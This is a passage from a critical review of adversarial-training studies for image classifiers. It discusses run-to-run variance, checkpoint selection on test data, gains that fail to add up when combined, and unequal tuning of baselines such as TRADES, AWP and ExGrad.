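| Pang and colleagues, five runs | WRN-34-10 with TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Many papers report a single run of each method. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.2, or about 0.28. Two equally good methods will then differ by more than 0.55 points about one time in twenty. On MNIST, with a standard deviation of 1.4, that threshold is almost four points. Reliably detecting a true gain of 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 would take seven or eight runs of each method.

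Pang's TRADES results at the nearly identical budgets of 0.031 and 8/255 show how misleading single runs can be. Networks trained at the two budgets differed by up to 0.8 points under AutoAttack, and the pair with that difference differed by 1.1 points under PGD-10. Averaged over five runs at each budget, the AutoAttack difference was only 0.3 points.

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* compares eight methods on a WRN-28-10, but its main table lists no variation between runs. Five of the eight have AutoAttack accuracies between 51.7% and 52.2%, so retraining could easily change their order. The proposed method, HICAT, scored 54.6%, 1.5 points above the next best, a much larger gap than chance usually produces.

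Gowal and colleagues reported the better of two runs for most settings, but the average of ten runs for ordinary PGD training. With a standard deviation of 0.23 points, the better of two runs beats the average by about 0.13 points, so this difference in reporting explains little of TRADES' 1.1-point lead.

### Checkpoints chosen on test images

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the test images inflates the result, because some checkpoints do well on those particular images by chance. Rice and colleagues chose checkpoints this way when they compared PGD training with TRADES, and noted that it leaks information from the test set. The bias was small when they checked it on a smaller network, where choosing checkpoints with held-out images gave almost the same result.

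Reporting only the best checkpoint can inflate accuracy more for a method whose accuracy fluctuates more. Suppose that 20 checkpoints are equally good and their measured accuracies vary only by chance. The best will score about 0.6 points above the average if the standard deviation is 0.3 points, and about 1.9 points above if it is 1 point. Two equally good methods with these standard deviations would then appear to differ by more than a point.

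In Rice's experiment with extra unlabelled photographs, robust accuracy fluctuated over the last epochs, with a mean of 52.9% and a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The mean was about the same as the accuracy of PGD training with early stopping, while the best checkpoint reached 59.8%, about seven points higher. Later studies confirmed that extra photographs help, but it would be hard to tell from this experiment alone how much of that difference was real.

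The attack used to choose the checkpoint also matters. MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images, tends to produce some gradient masking. One of Gowal and colleagues' largest networks, trained with MART, had 71.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.6% under stronger attacks. A weak attack could favour the checkpoints with the most masking, even when it is run on held-out images, so Gowal and colleagues recommend using strong attacks to choose checkpoints too.

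Ye and colleagues still chose checkpoints by PGD accuracy on the test set in 2026. They did this for every method, which removes the most obvious unfairness, but a method whose accuracy fluctuates more would still benefit more from this choice.

### Gains that do not add up

Papers often measure each improvement separately against the same baseline, which can suggest that the gains add up when the improvements are combined. Pang and colleagues also trained a WRN-34-10 with several of their changes at once. The table compares that network's AutoAttack accuracy with the default network's 52.19% plus the separate effects given in earlier sections.

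| Combination | Sum of separate effects | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus, smoothing 0.1 | 53.25% | 53.01% |
| Softplus, smoothing 0.2 | 53.51% | 52.91% |
| Softplus, smoothing 0.1, evaluation mode | 52.99% | 52.21% |
| Softplus, smoothing 0.2, evaluation mode | 53.25% | 52.10% |

Every combination gains less robust accuracy than the sum of its settings' separate gains, and the last one is no more robust than the default. Its shortfall of 1.15 points is about twice what chance would typically produce in a calculation from five single runs, so the evidence is only suggestive. The last two rows are close to the recipe of Pang and colleagues, who recommend evaluation mode and suggest trying smoothing and a smooth activation. These two combinations improved clean accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 points but did not improve robust accuracy.

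Two improvements can overlap because they fix the same problem. Cutout, mixup and early stopping, for example, all reduce robust overfitting. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, cutout and mixup raised the robust accuracy of the best checkpoint by at most 0.4 points. A paper that compared only networks from the end of training could report a gain that early stopping alone would have given.

Some gains roughly add up when the changes are combined. Gowal and colleagues found that on a WRN-28-10, TRADES added 1.1 points of robust accuracy, weight averaging 1.4 and the SiLU activation 0.8, for a total of 3.3. Using all three on a WRN-34-20 raised robust accuracy by 3.9 points over PGD training, from 52.9% to 56.8%. The batch size also changed, so the comparison is only rough.

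### Tuning each method equally

Training every method with the same recipe removes differences in weight decay and schedule, but the recipe may suit one method better than another. Networks with ELU or tanh activations, for example, need a lower weight decay than the usual 0.0005. Most recipes in use come from work on PGD training. Pang and colleagues point out that an effective method may look worse than it is if its published code uses poor settings, and they ask researchers to retrain older methods with well-tuned settings.

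A common compromise is to share the basic settings and tune only the new method's own parameter. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tunes the weight of its new penalty on held-out images. The older methods keep the parameters from their original papers but use the new method's learning rate, batch size and weight decay. An older method could therefore be trained with a penalty weight that was chosen for a different weight decay.

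Ye and colleagues' evaluation of their method, ExGrad, shows how much the baseline's tuning can matter. ExGrad builds on adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). Ye and colleagues tried three values of ExGrad's main parameter, the radius, but ran the AWP baseline at only one perturbation size, 0.01. That is twice the largest value that worked well in the original AWP experiments.

The table gives AutoAttack accuracy with the smallest of the three radii, which Ye and colleagues consider the most balanced setting on CIFAR-10.

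| Dataset and network | PGD training | AWP | ExGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-4 | 49.1% | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 51.8% | 53.5% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-4 | 24.4% | 25.8% | 27.5% |
| ImageNet-100, WRN-28-4 | 44.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% |

On CIFAR-10, ExGrad's lead over AWP is at most half a point, and standard deviations over three runs are 0.1 to 0.4 points, so the lead could be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, the lead of 1.75 points is far larger than the variation between runs. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, ExGrad beats AWP by 2.2 points but PGD training by only 0.6. AWP did worse than PGD training there, which suggests that AWP's perturbation size was wrong for that dataset.

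*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is the closest recent work to a comparison of equally tuned methods. It covers 40 pretrained networks, six small datasets and three ways of fine-tuning, with 1,440 configurations in all. It optimises the training settings for each configuration, whereas earlier benchmarks used one set throughout. It fixes the TRADES penalty weight at 1, so TRADES has no extra parameter to tune. TRADES did better than PGD-style training overall, and significantly better in networks with 80 to 90 million weights.

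The low penalty weight makes this result more convincing, because TRADES was less robust at low weights in Ye's experiments. But both methods used an attack that raises the cross-entropy loss, whereas the original TRADES attack raises the KL term. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, switching to the cross-entropy attack raised TRADES's robust accuracy from 51.9% to 52.8%, so the study may have tested a slightly better version of the method. The study also fine-tuned pretrained networks at a budget of 4/255 and counted accuracy under blur, noise and other ordinary image damage, so the result may not carry over to CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch at 8/255. There still seems to be no comparison of equally tuned methods for those networks.

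Computing time is one likely reason. Ye and colleagues report 44 seconds per epoch for PGD training of a WRN-28-4 on an H100 GPU, or about two and a half hours for 200 epochs. Trying four learning rates with four weight decays, three times each, would take 48 runs and almost five days for each method, and larger networks would take longer. Giving the older method as many trials as the new one takes much less time. In Ye's comparison, trying two more perturbation sizes for AWP would have taken six extra runs on each dataset and network.
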